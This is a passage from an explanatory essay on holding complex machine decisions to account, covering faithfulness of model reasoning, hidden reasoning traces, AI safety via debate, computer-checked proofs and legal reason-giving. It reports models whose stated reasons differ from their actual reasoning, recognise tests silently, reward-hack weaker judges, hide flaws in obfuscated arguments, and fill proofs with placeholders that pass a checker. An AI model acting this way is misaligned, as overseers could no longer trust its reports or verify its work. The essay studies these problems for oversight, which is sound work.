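The result was 6,778 scorings of defences, counting each judge's separately. Most models defended themselves competently, averaging between 0.71 and 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 18.2% of the scorings, the defence failed outright on at least one criterion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 accounted for about two-thirds of those failures, with rates of 54.8% and 50.6%. The other seven models had failure rates between 1.0% and 12.8%.

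Failed defences usually gave too little support for the verdict, and they contained more words such as "might" and "perhaps". They seldom strayed off the point. Models contradicted themselves or abandoned their position in only about 2% of scorings. More often, they weakened a claim when challenged. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring cannot distinguish a fair concession from an evasion. A high failure rate may therefore mean that a model argues badly or that it concedes real difficulties exposed by a question.

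In the eight models whose reasoning the researchers could compare with their justifications, the main type of argument was the same in only 58% to 80% of dilemmas, depending on the model. Arguments that an action serves some value fell from about 72% of the reasoning to 67% of the justifications, while arguments from consequences rose from about 8% to 16%. A model might, for example, decide that someone should keep a promise because loyalty matters, then tell the reader that breaking it would hurt the family. Henselmans and colleagues suggest that consequences are easier to defend in a short text. Someone who read only the justifications would overestimate how much the models' reasoning relied on consequences.

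A change of argument isn't necessarily deceptive. A decision can have several good reasons, and people often mention the one their listener will care about. One model assigned all the labels, so some of the apparent changes may come from inconsistent labelling. A matching argument doesn't prove faithfulness either, since the hint experiments show that written reasoning can omit what influenced the answer.

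For all eight models, the written reasoning was better defended than the justification, though the differences were small, mostly between 0.01 and 0.04 on the same scale. One likely cause is that a model writes its reasoning while it is still deciding, so it goes through drawbacks and tradeoffs that it later leaves out of a polished answer, and critical questions tend to be about these.

The advantage may also come from how the experiment was run. Models normally can't see their earlier reasoning, so the researchers pasted it back in. A model defending its reasoning therefore had both texts to draw on, while a model defending its justification had only the justification. The reasoning was also usually longer, but length doesn't seem to explain the advantage, because Claude defended its reasoning better even though it was shorter than its justification. Ruling out an effect of the pasting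 would require repeating the test with the same texts available in both cases.

Using models as judges is another weakness. In 89.6% of cases the two judges agreed on whether a defence had failed, and a human reviewer settled the rest. But two models may share a bias toward the same style of argument, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was a judge, the only classifier and one of the models being judged. It does not seem to have favoured its own defences, since GPT-5.4 found them insufficient about as often as Claude did.

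A model's stated reasons can also fail to match its choice. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) graded more than 600 answers by 13 models to six classic dilemmas, using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The stages run from fear of punishment to universal principles, and 86% of the answers fell in the top two, compared with roughly 20% for people. Most models made choices that broadly fitted their reasons, but some cited high moral principles and then chose as a person concerned with rules or social approval might. Kasat and colleagues call this pattern moral decoupling.

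This is weaker evidence of false reasons than it seems, because a choice alone does not show which stage of moral reasoning produced it. One person may refuse to steal a drug out of fear and another on principle, just as the two reservoir planners made identical releases for different reasons. The study gives better evidence that models use the same elevated language whatever the dilemma, so that language is a poor guide to what produced their choices.

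### When outsiders cannot read the reasoning

Some companies do not let outsiders read their models' reasoning. Henselmans and colleagues received GPT-5.4's reasoning only in encrypted form, so they could score only its justifications. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, they compared the justifications with company-supplied summaries rather than the full reasoning, and they cite evidence that such summaries can misrepresent the original.

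An outside forum in this position has only the justification, the less well defended of the two texts, so it can't learn whether the argument changed after the decision. If the reservoir machine had written in March that the minister wanted a full lake for the marina, and then told the farmers that the reason was drinking water, only the company that ran it would know. A summary might help, but it would come from that company, which has an interest in how the machine appears.

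A law could let courts or auditors read the full reasoning in confidence, as Lazar allows for explanations that would be harmful to publish. This would help only as far as the reasoning is informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading it. The news site Forkast links the change to a design called recurrent depth, which leaves less legible traces of how the model works.

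### People also misreport their reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment much like the hint tests. Shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. They chose the pair on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. When asked why, they talked about the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. When the researchers suggested that position had played a part, almost everyone denied it.

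The shoppers' explanations were sincere but invented, which psychologists call confabulation. A model can also give unfaithful reasons without intending to deceive. But Plunkett and colleagues cite evidence that people can sometimes explain their own choices accurately.

Institutions have learned not to depend too heavily on self-reports. An official may not rule on her brother's building permit, even if she sincerely believes she can be impartial. The region could likewise keep the minister's memos out of its machine's files, which would be more reliable than asking the machine whether the memos had influenced it.

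A machine is easier to check than a person in one respect. Engineers can run the same model on the same March decision a thousand times, with and without the memo. Nisbett and Wilson could show that position swayed the shoppers as a group, but they could not make one shopper forget the first choice and choose again with the pairs rearranged.

Researchers can also examine and alter a model's internal activity, which no forum could do to an official. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* cites research in which such methods recovered some hidden objectives that the written reasoning had not revealed. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, describes how Anthropic looked inside one of its models for signs that it recognised a test without saying so. Because a model can represent a fact without acting on it, the company then suppressed the relevant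 activity to study whether the model's behaviour changed.

Henselmans and colleagues judge that researchers can use these methods to trace some causes inside smaller models but can't yet confirm that a verdict rested on morally relevant considerations. An auditor also has to guess what to look for, and one who had never heard of the marina would probably not search for it. When a forum investigates an official, it can draw on colleagues, diaries and known friendships to form that guess. A machine is therefore easier to check than a person if the auditor has full access to it and a definite suspicion, but it may be harder to check if the auditor has only its justification.

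### The worth of a sound but unfaithful justification

*Follow the Norm* defends the use of stated reasons even if the machine composed them after the decision. In Bovens's scheme, a forum judges the account an actor offers, not processes nobody can observe. To test whether such accounts reveal anything about how a model was trained, the study trained copies of three small models on reversed social norms about fairness and cheating, then gave them dilemmas about secrets and favouritism. The original version of one model, LLaMA, mostly cited rules or moral principles. In the copy trained on reversed norms, 85% of the reasons appealed to self-interest, such as protecting a reputation. An auditor who read them would have had good grounds to inspect the training data.

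Adding a standing instruction in favour of honesty and fairness was enough to remove the clue. Every reason the researchers then sampled from that copy cited moral principles. The samples were small, about 20 per condition, but the effect was large. An auditor therefore needs to see a machine's instructions as well as its reasons.

Coherence doesn't guarantee good conduct either. On a larger test, 63.4% of the retrained LLaMA's answers both broke the norm and were internally consistent, compared with 8.3% of the original's. *Follow the Norm* argues that a clear, consistent defence of a harmful act is harder to contest than a muddled one. So a machine could do well under the questioning that Henselmans and colleagues devised and still do harm.

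The release was permissible if the towns' need for drinking water was real and outweighed the farmer's loss, even if the real cause was the marina. Under Babic and colleagues' approach, a permissible decision may be all she is owed. If the authority publicly adopts the drinking-water explanation, she can also use it to demand her water in any year when the towns have plenty.

However, the board should not rely on the explanation to uncover favouritism or to predict the machine, which might hold water back for the marina even in a wet year. The board could treat the explanation like a barrister's brief, which may argue very well for a decision but is not evidence of how the client reached it.

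## Can questioning by other machines replace human understanding?

A board could check a machine's 30-year reservoir plan by having a second machine challenge its claims, much as a judge hears from barristers on both sides. Instead of finding the plan's flaws themselves, board members would only have to recognise a flaw that the second machine identified and the first could not rebut.

### How a debate narrows a dispute

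Three researchers then at OpenAI developed this idea in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Their basic version works as follows.

1. Two equally capable machines receive a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, which can attack anything the other has claimed.
3. After a fixed number of statements, a human judge decides which machine said the most true and useful things.
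4. One machine's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from letting a mistake pass.

Suppose two machines, Alice and Bob, debate where a human judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can decide the debate by checking that one fact, without comparing every beach, price and weather forecast. Because a single exposed flaw can lose the debate, each machine should attack the claim that the other is least able to defend. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice can't evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end. Their proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which they say only experiments can establish.

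A debate about the reservoir could start with the machine's claim that its plan has the highest weighted total. A rival machine names a plan that it says scores higher, so nobody has to examine the other 10¹⁰⁸ or so plans. The two machines then disagree about the first plan's total, which is the sum of 4,320 entries, one for each objective in each month. The first machine must state how much of the total comes from the first 15 years and how much from the last 15. If the total is wrong, at least one of those two figures is also wrong, and the rival picks a wrong one. The first machine then splits that figure in the same way, and so on.

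After at most 13 splits, only one entry remains, such as the irrigation score for August of year 19. The board has to check that each pair of halves adds up, then judge that entry, perhaps by asking an agronomist how much water maize needs. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers.

Weather complicates this because the first machine, if it can choose the weather as it describes the plan, can make every month slightly favourable. No single month would look odd, but 360 such months in a row would almost never happen. Irving and colleagues concede that their simple procedure fails when chance plays a part. The region could fix 1,000 weather sequences before the debate, which would raise the number of entries to 4.32 million but add only ten splits. The verdict would then hold only for those sequences, and Irving and colleagues doubt that machines could learn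 to debate well under such a rule if small early differences have large later effects.

### What debate could achieve in theory

To estimate how far debate could extend the range of questions a judge can decide, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square.

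If this judge reads a single argument for the answer "yes", it can settle any problem in the class NP. For these problems, every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, as it can check a completed sudoku. If the judge instead hears a debate with optimal play, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. PSPACE contains all of NP, and most researchers believe it also contains much harder problems, such as who would win a board game of limited length if both sides played perfectly.

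The extra power comes from the replies. Let H be the judge's test, q the question and each x a statement. Then the answer is "yes" in the following cases:

- Single argument: there is an x such that H(q, x) = 1.
- Debate: there is an x₀ such that, for every reply x₁, there is an x₂, and so on, such that H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

In a debate, the first machine needs an answer to everything its rival could say, whereas the single argument only has to pass the test. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that, for essentially this class of problems, the number of points the judge must inspect in the transcript grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Similarly, in the reservoir debate, a thousand times more entries required only ten more splits.

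The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- Both machines play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power.
- The judge applies the test without error.
- The question has a correct answer, and the test identifies it.
- The machines compete and never collude.
- Neither machine can fake the evidence it reveals.

Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real machines to solve everything in PSPACE. They ran a small experiment with a program that recognised handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. Then two machines that could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, the first arguing for the true digit and the second for a false one. The true digit won 88.9% of the time when the second machine had to commit to its false digit beforehand, and 74.4% when it didn't. This suggests that a board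 should make a machine record its figures before questioning starts.

### Flaws that neither side can locate

The assumption of perfect play causes trouble even when both debaters are human. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew contained a mistake, but neither could find it. This became known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

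For example, suppose a very large number is the product of two primes. A quick test can show that it has factors without revealing them, and no one knows an efficient way to find them. A dishonest machine claims that the number has no factors, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains one. Its rival can show that at least one of these claims is false but not which. Each time the rival guesses, the dishonest machine divides the chosen range into ten smaller ones, and the debate will probably end on a claim that happens to be true.

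A long honest argument may look much the same to a judge as one that contains an error. If an argument has 10,000 steps and one of them is wrong, checking 100 at random gives only a 1% chance of finding the error. A judge who checks 100 steps and finds them all correct has learned almost nothing about whether the conclusion is right.

The reservoir debate has the same weakness, because the rival can pick the false half only if it can work out the correct figures. The rival may have learned from thousands of simulated rivers that such plans end in floods, yet be unable to identify which claim about soil, rainfall or floodgates is mistaken. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no supporting argument small or robust enough for a debate to verify. They point out that experts are often rightly confident of things they could not prove step by step to a layperson in a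 reasonable time. Even an honest debater may have to defend its conclusion with an argument unlike the reasoning that led to it, so a debate can test whether the stated reasons support a decision but not whether they produced it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) respond in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* by giving the second machine an easier job. The first machine, the prover, still breaks its claim into smaller ones. The second, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. The prover must then pick a claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low. This continues until a human judges the last claim. The prover gains from the estimator's errors only if it has correctly predicted their direction.

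Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither machine can identify it. The estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. The prover can't exploit this because it can only pick a claim at random. It will most likely pick a true one, for which the estimate was off by 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point, so hiding a flaw gains the prover very little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average, an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover without using vastly more computing power.

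An honest prover can win too, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly change the conclusion. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, it remains true that most studies support the drug even if reviewers discredit a tenth of them. The method rejects some sound but unstable arguments because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. It might accept a river plan that is far better than its rivals but reject one that wins narrowly after thousands of small adjustments, even if that plan is the best. Rejecting the best plan is tolerable if the region has a decent one to fall back on.

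The guarantee's bound on the estimator's computation also grows with 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of claims at each step. This factor is 64 for two claims and about 69 billion for twelve, so the machines would have to compare twelve objectives a few at a time. An early version of the proof defined stability wrongly, which undermined the main theorem, but three of the authors later found and fixed the error.

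### What happened when people and machines judged debates

Two sets of experiments in 2024 differed on how much debate helps a judge. Khan and colleagues had language models argue about a text that the judge could not see, and the judge did better after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. Kenton and colleagues tested weaker models as judges of stronger ones on tasks such as mathematics and coding, often without hidden information, and found smaller and less consistent gains. Some of debate's early success may therefore have come from the debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked. A board that has the whole plan but can't evaluate it has a different problem.

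Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied that problem using code and logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, where the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In these three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism as if it were testimony. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that a board should test whether its examiner finds errors that the board would miss.

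The newest evidence about human judges is more encouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Each participant chose between two specific statements before and after reading a debate or questioning a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for either statement.

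| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, individual judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser, individual judges | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, groups using a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped people correct false beliefs, but individual judges still got more than 40% of answers wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Groups did better. Results for AI judges were mixed. For example, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall might be due to chance.

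Machines trained to win debates may also learn to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model accepted its solutions. The model learned to get wrong solutions accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge accurate for much longer and raised the model's best score from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when training used the true answers. But this worked only after the researchers limited the length of the criticisms, because the critic had been winning almost every debate by writing more. Human judges have similar weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested 369 people and found that rhetoric unrelated to the truth moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that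 used it.

All the 2026 experiments used questions with known answers, so the researchers could count the judges' mistakes. They couldn't do that for a 30-year plan, because nobody knows the right answers.

### Proofs that people can trust without following them

In mathematics, a proof can be checked without being understood. In September 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Dozens of AI agents took 11 days to write it in Lean, a language in which a program can check every logical step. The proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. In October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a similar proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About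 100 mathematicians wrote the original argument, which filled about 15,000 pages, and the Lean version has 43.1 million lines. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that they found a problem in one published argument while producing the Lean version and took another route.

A person can trust these results without following the proofs. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had a five-year grant to put Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* describes how he checked Anthropic's version. He compiled the code himself and ran the standard checking tool. He then had an AI agent pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and inspected the hundred or so it found for signs of cheating. Another program confirmed that the proved theorem matched the one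 in the mathematicians' shared library. The proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms.

Checks like these matter because a Lean proof establishes only the statement written in the code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises testing AI-written code before relying on it, and reports that Lean itself once had a soundness bug. But the tests are far shorter than the proof, and anyone with the software can repeat them. Debate can only approximate this, because its final step relies on a fallible person.

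### Why a tradeoff has no such checker

Engineers could prove some things about a river plan in much the same way. A program could confirm that every town gets at least the minimum amount of drinking water in each of 1,000 agreed weather sequences. If the model of the river is small enough, the program could also prove that no other plan has a higher weighted total.

When a full proof is impractical, people can check random parts of a machine's claim. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when someone can accept a claim this way without seeing inside the machine. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but also gives a true one another chance to fail. Suppose 1% of a plan's 4.32 million entries are wrong. An auditor needs 299 random checks for a 95% chance of finding an error. But if she wrongly fails 1% of correct entries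 and rejects a plan after one failed check, a perfect plan has only a 5% chance of passing all 299. Each check therefore has to be so easy that she almost never gets it wrong.

These methods require a claim that is definitely true or false, and Zhang, Foster and Sedoc exclude all other claims from their model. The claim that a tradeoff is right doesn't qualify until someone states what would make it right. In the earlier choice between farms and salmon, a program could prove which policy is best for any given weight on farming, but the board would still have to decide which weight to use. If the two policies are incommensurable, there may be no correct weight.

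A board might agree on the weights and then ask for a proof, but the statement to be proved about the reservoir could itself be too long to understand, because it might have to include thousands of exchange rates. Fermat's Last Theorem, by contrast, has a very long proof but can be stated in one sentence. A board that couldn't follow the statement about the reservoir would know that a program had proved something, but not whether it was what the region wanted.

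Forecasts are a separate obstacle because a proof can show that the farms will have enough water if the rain follows a certain model, but not that the rain will follow it. Park (2026) points out in *Automation Without Understanding* that a valid proof can rest on false premises, serve the wrong objective or answer a badly specified question.

Debate handles tradeoffs a little better because the human judge can supply an unwritten standard. A board may find it easier to decide whether to accept one dry wetland in year 19 to avoid one power cut than to approve thousands of exchange rates. Irving and colleagues also want judges to reward a machine that successfully argues that a question has no clear answer, for instance because Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. But two reasonable boards could give opposite verdicts on the wetland, and the debate would then have revealed their values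 without finding a mistake in the plan.

Irving and colleagues are confident that focusing on one consideration works when considerations simply add up, but unsure whether it works in general. Fairness is a likely exception. A long run of losses for the farmers may be unfair even if each loss can be justified in a separate debate, so the rival would have to debate the pattern itself. The board would then have to say how many losses in a row are too many.

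### What people lose when they stop understanding

People may oversee a machine less well once they stop understanding its results, even if the results are right. Park argues this in an essay about American mathematics, which calls a proof a product and understanding a capacity. Automated systems eventually fail in ways their designers did not foresee, and someone then has to trace the failure to its cause. That requires people with years of training, whom a country can't produce on demand. For the same reason, an automated water plant still employs engineers who understand water chemistry.

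Park's main example is a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. Nine mathematicians verified the argument, simplified it and put it into a form others could build on. When one team then tried to translate the result into Lean with an automated system, the system filled gaps with placeholders that passed the checker but proved nothing. People who understood the mathematics were needed to see what was missing. Park concludes that computer checking draws on human understanding of mathematics rather than replacing it.

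The same concern has led some mathematicians who welcome computer checking to urge caution. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn that rushing to translate all of mathematics into a form computers can check could do lasting damage. Anthropic also says that a computer-checked proof should not replace an account that people can understand.

Park's essay offers examples but no measurements, and the examples do not show how much understanding oversight needs. A town can govern its water plant even though few residents know chemistry. Machines may also become better than people at tracing failures, including their own, as they already have at some kinds of mathematics. But someone still has to recognise that a result is a failure. Buzzard could tell what the Fermat proof was supposed to establish because he knew the subject. A board that had stopped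 employing hydrologists might not notice that the reservoir machine had protected the lake's average level when the wetlands needed seasonal floods, so it would have no reason to ask any machine about the mistake.

In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the AI researcher Sam Bowman sets a more demanding aim for debate. He hopes that whenever people rely on a machine's answer, the process will lead back to a setting in which a human fully understood why the answer was correct. This is hard to achieve when a debate settles a whole plan by examining one entry. The judge in the holiday example learns that the passport will arrive in time, but not everything that makes Bali a good choice.

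### Whom a forum trusts when it relies on machine examiners

Forums have long delegated some of their questioning. Parliaments rely on auditors, and courts rely on expert witnesses. In Henselmans and colleagues' study of moral verdicts, AI models chose the critical questions and scored the answers. A forum can delegate questioning and still hold an actor accountable in Bovens's sense, as long as the forum itself judges the actor's answers.

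A board that hears two machines dispute an irrigation figure, looks at the evidence and decides between them is still judging. It understands less than the machines do, but it could rule against either. If the board instead approves the plan after being told that the examiner found no serious flaw, it now trusts the examiner rather than the planning machine. That trust may be justified. Buzzard trusts Lean in a similar way, but Lean applies fixed rules, and other people can rerun the check. An AI examiner may be as opaque as the machine it examines, and using a third machine to check the examiner would raise the same problem.

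The board can test an examiner by giving it plans in which engineers have planted errors, then counting how many it finds. If it finds 45 out of 50, the board has some reason to rely on it for errors of those kinds. The test provides little evidence about whether the examiner would find errors the engineers never thought of, or report a flaw that its supplier preferred to hide.

It also matters that the examiner is independent of the machine it questions. Carro and colleagues used the same model for both sides of a debate, which Irving and colleagues recommend to keep the sides equally strong. But if that model has not detected that the dam's foundations are weak, neither copy will mention it, and their agreement will be poor evidence that the plan is sound. The farmers could be allowed to bring an examiner built by another company and trained on different data. They could also question the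 plan themselves, since they know their own land.

Using debate to train a machine also differs from using it to examine what the machine has done. Irving and colleagues designed debate mainly to train machines to give answers they could defend. Once trained, a machine can answer without an opponent or judge. Such training might produce a better reservoir plan, but it would give a farmer who lost her crop in March nothing to question. For the region to be accountable to her, she or someone acting for her must be able to start a debate about that release, see the transcript and challenge the result.

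If the board can't tell which machine is right and always follows the examiner with the better record, it can still hold people accountable for the arrangement. It can ask the minister why she chose that examiner, who paid for it, and what happened to its warnings. She can answer those questions without understanding the plan, but the farmer won't learn from her answers whether the March release was right.

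## What reasons do courts and laws demand for decisions this complex?

For more than a century, judges have reviewed decisions they could not have made themselves. They rule on drug approvals, reactor designs and pollution limits without being pharmacologists or engineers. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* recounts that in 1984, as the US Supreme Court deliberated over an air pollution case, Justice John Paul Stevens reportedly admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." But American courts do not always defer to agencies. They require agencies to give reasons, and they test those reasons in a limited way.

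### Reviewing experts without repeating their work

The leading case is about car safety. In 1977 the US Department of Transportation required new cars to have either airbags or seatbelts that fasten automatically. The department's road safety agency expected manufacturers to put airbags in 60% of new cars, but by 1981 they planned to use automatic belts in about 99%, and people could easily detach most of these belts permanently. The agency concluded that it could no longer predict a significant gain in safety from the requirement, which would cost about $1 billion to implement. It withdrew the requirement, and insurers sued.

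In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* (1983), Justice White wrote for the Supreme Court that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". A court may not substitute its judgement for the agency's. It will normally reject a decision only if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, entirely ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a conclusion so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of opinion could explain it.

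The agency lost because its published statement did not contain one sentence about requiring airbags. That was the obvious response if detachable belts would not work, and the agency still considered airbags effective. A judge could notice the omission without knowing how an airbag works. Lawyers defending the withdrawal offered reasons in court, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars, but White refused to consider them because an agency's decision must stand on the reasons the agency itself gave.

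The justices disagreed more about the belts. In surveys, drivers used automatic belts more than twice as often as manual ones, but the agency doubted that these drivers were typical. White left that question to the agency's expertise. Five of the nine justices still held that the agency had overlooked inertia, meaning that an automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it. The other four found the agency's explanation adequate. The Court sent the matter back for the agency to reconsider.

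A court could review a river authority in much the same way. It could check whether the authority's record covered every objective named in the statute and whether the figures supported the conclusion. If the authority had dropped a release rule that had worked for years and never discussed keeping it for dry years, a judge could notice the omission without following a 30-year calculation. The authority would not have to discuss all 10¹⁰⁸ possible plans. White accepted that agencies need not consider every conceivable alternative, but he required discussion of airbags because they were already part of the existing standard.

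However, the test is designed to catch human mistakes, such as a busy official forgetting about the fish. A machine that scores all twelve objectives never omits one entirely, even if its weight on fish is too small to ever affect a decision. A court that looked only for omissions would therefore approve almost any of its plans. To find out whether the fish had affected the plan, the court would have to ask for the weights. If it then objected that the weight on fish was too low, it would be close to making the tradeoff itself, which the test forbids.

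The rule against late reasons also conflicts with Babic and colleagues' view that people can supply a justification after the decision. Under *State Farm*, the authority could not defend the March release with reasons its engineers discovered after the farmer sued. But its staff would probably satisfy the rule if they read the machine's recommendation and wrote down good reasons for it before approving it, even if those reasons had nothing to do with why the machine made the recommendation.

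Courts are especially deferential to agencies' uncertain forecasts. Also in 1983, the Supreme Court upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that permanent storage of nuclear waste would have no significant effect on the environment. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* explains that the Court thought judges should defer when an agency has to estimate something as uncertain as the progress of technology. (In 2024 the Court stopped deferring to agencies on the meaning of ambiguous statutes, but that is a question of law.) A 30-year river plan depends on similar forecasts, so judges would probably examine them less closely than the rest of the plan, even though they are its most doubtful part.

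### How a stated reason binds its author

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in 1995 that giving a reason is a kind of commitment, because a reason is more general than the decision it supports. Suppose a librarian lets a student keep a book for an extra week and explains that the student has been ill. She has committed herself, at least provisionally, to doing the same for the next student who falls ill. She would have made no such commitment if she had just said yes. She can still refuse the next student if another reader is waiting for the book, but she has to explain what makes the case different.

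Agencies can also depart from their earlier reasons. In a 2009 case about swearing on television, Justice Scalia applied the *State Farm* test and upheld the broadcasting regulator's stricter policy. An agency must show that it knows it is changing its policy, but it does not have to convince a court that its new reasons are better than its old ones.

Suppose the river authority explains the low release in March by saying that the lake was less than 40% full. The following March the lake is 38% full, and the machine sets a high release. Heavy snow in the mountains might explain the difference. But if the machine's weights shift with circumstances, the two decisions may differ because of hundreds of small changes. Nobody could then say what distinguishes the two cases, and the reason given in the first year would have committed the authority to very little.

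The region could make the reason binding by programming the machine to order a low release whenever the lake is below 40%. This would make the machine easier to predict, but it would turn an explanation of one decision into a rule for all of them that would sometimes give bad results in unforeseen circumstances. Because the releases are linked, a forced low release could also ruin the plan it interrupts.

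It may be better to bind the authority than the machine. The authority could test each reason it publishes against later decisions, report every exception, and either explain the exception or admit that it can't. If the lake's level correctly predicted 27 of the next 30 releases, farmers could use it for planning, with some caution. If it predicted only 16, it would be little better than a coin toss, and the authority should stop offering it as an explanation.

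Reasons can also improve a decision while someone is making it. *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) reports that people expect judges who have to write down their reasons to think harder and follow the law more closely, although many rulings come with few reasons or none. Reasons that a machine composes after choosing a release come too late to improve the choice.

### What the statutes require

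Some laws entitle people to an explanation without suing an agency. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people subject to certain automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because a credit agency's automated assessment rated her a poor risk.

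The Court held that the agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step would not be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency objected that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it would have to show the information to a regulator or court, which would weigh her interests against the agency's.

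The explanation must therefore be true to the real process and short enough for a layperson to understand. A lender whose score depends on a few facts can meet both requirements. For a very complex decision they may conflict, which is the problem Yampolskiy describes, applied to law. It is easier to tell the person affected how different data would have changed the decision. But Bordt and colleagues found that many such explanations can fit one decision, so the company has a lot of choice about which to give.

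The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on certain high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Under Article 86, the organisation must explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The Act's duties for these systems were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had come into force and postponed them. They are now due to start on 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation depends on the same classification of systems as those duties, so it will probably have little practical effect before then.

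In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant its specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but states that giving more than four is unlikely to help. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a separate statute, generally allows no more than four entries in the list of key factors that lowered a person's credit score.

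The commentary also suggests how to find the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who barely passed, then report the factors on which she fell furthest below that average. In this invented example, the pass mark is 100.

| Factor | Average for people who just passed | Applicant | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 25 | 15 |
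| Income | 30 | 26 | 4 |
| Years in current job | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Age of car | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 22 |

The lender would list payment history first, and the applicant would learn what mattered most. This works because every factor has its own points and the shortfalls add up to the total. In a neural network, the effect of income may depend on fifty other facts, so income has no points of its own to compare. Even with a simple scorecard, the applicant may not learn much, because the lender must disclose the age of her car if it was a principal reason but need not explain how an old car relates to repaying a loan.

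These laws assume that a decision has a few main reasons. Many loan decisions do, but one reservoir plan may be better than another because of many small advantages. In that case, even an accurate list of the largest differences between the plans can favour the wrong one.

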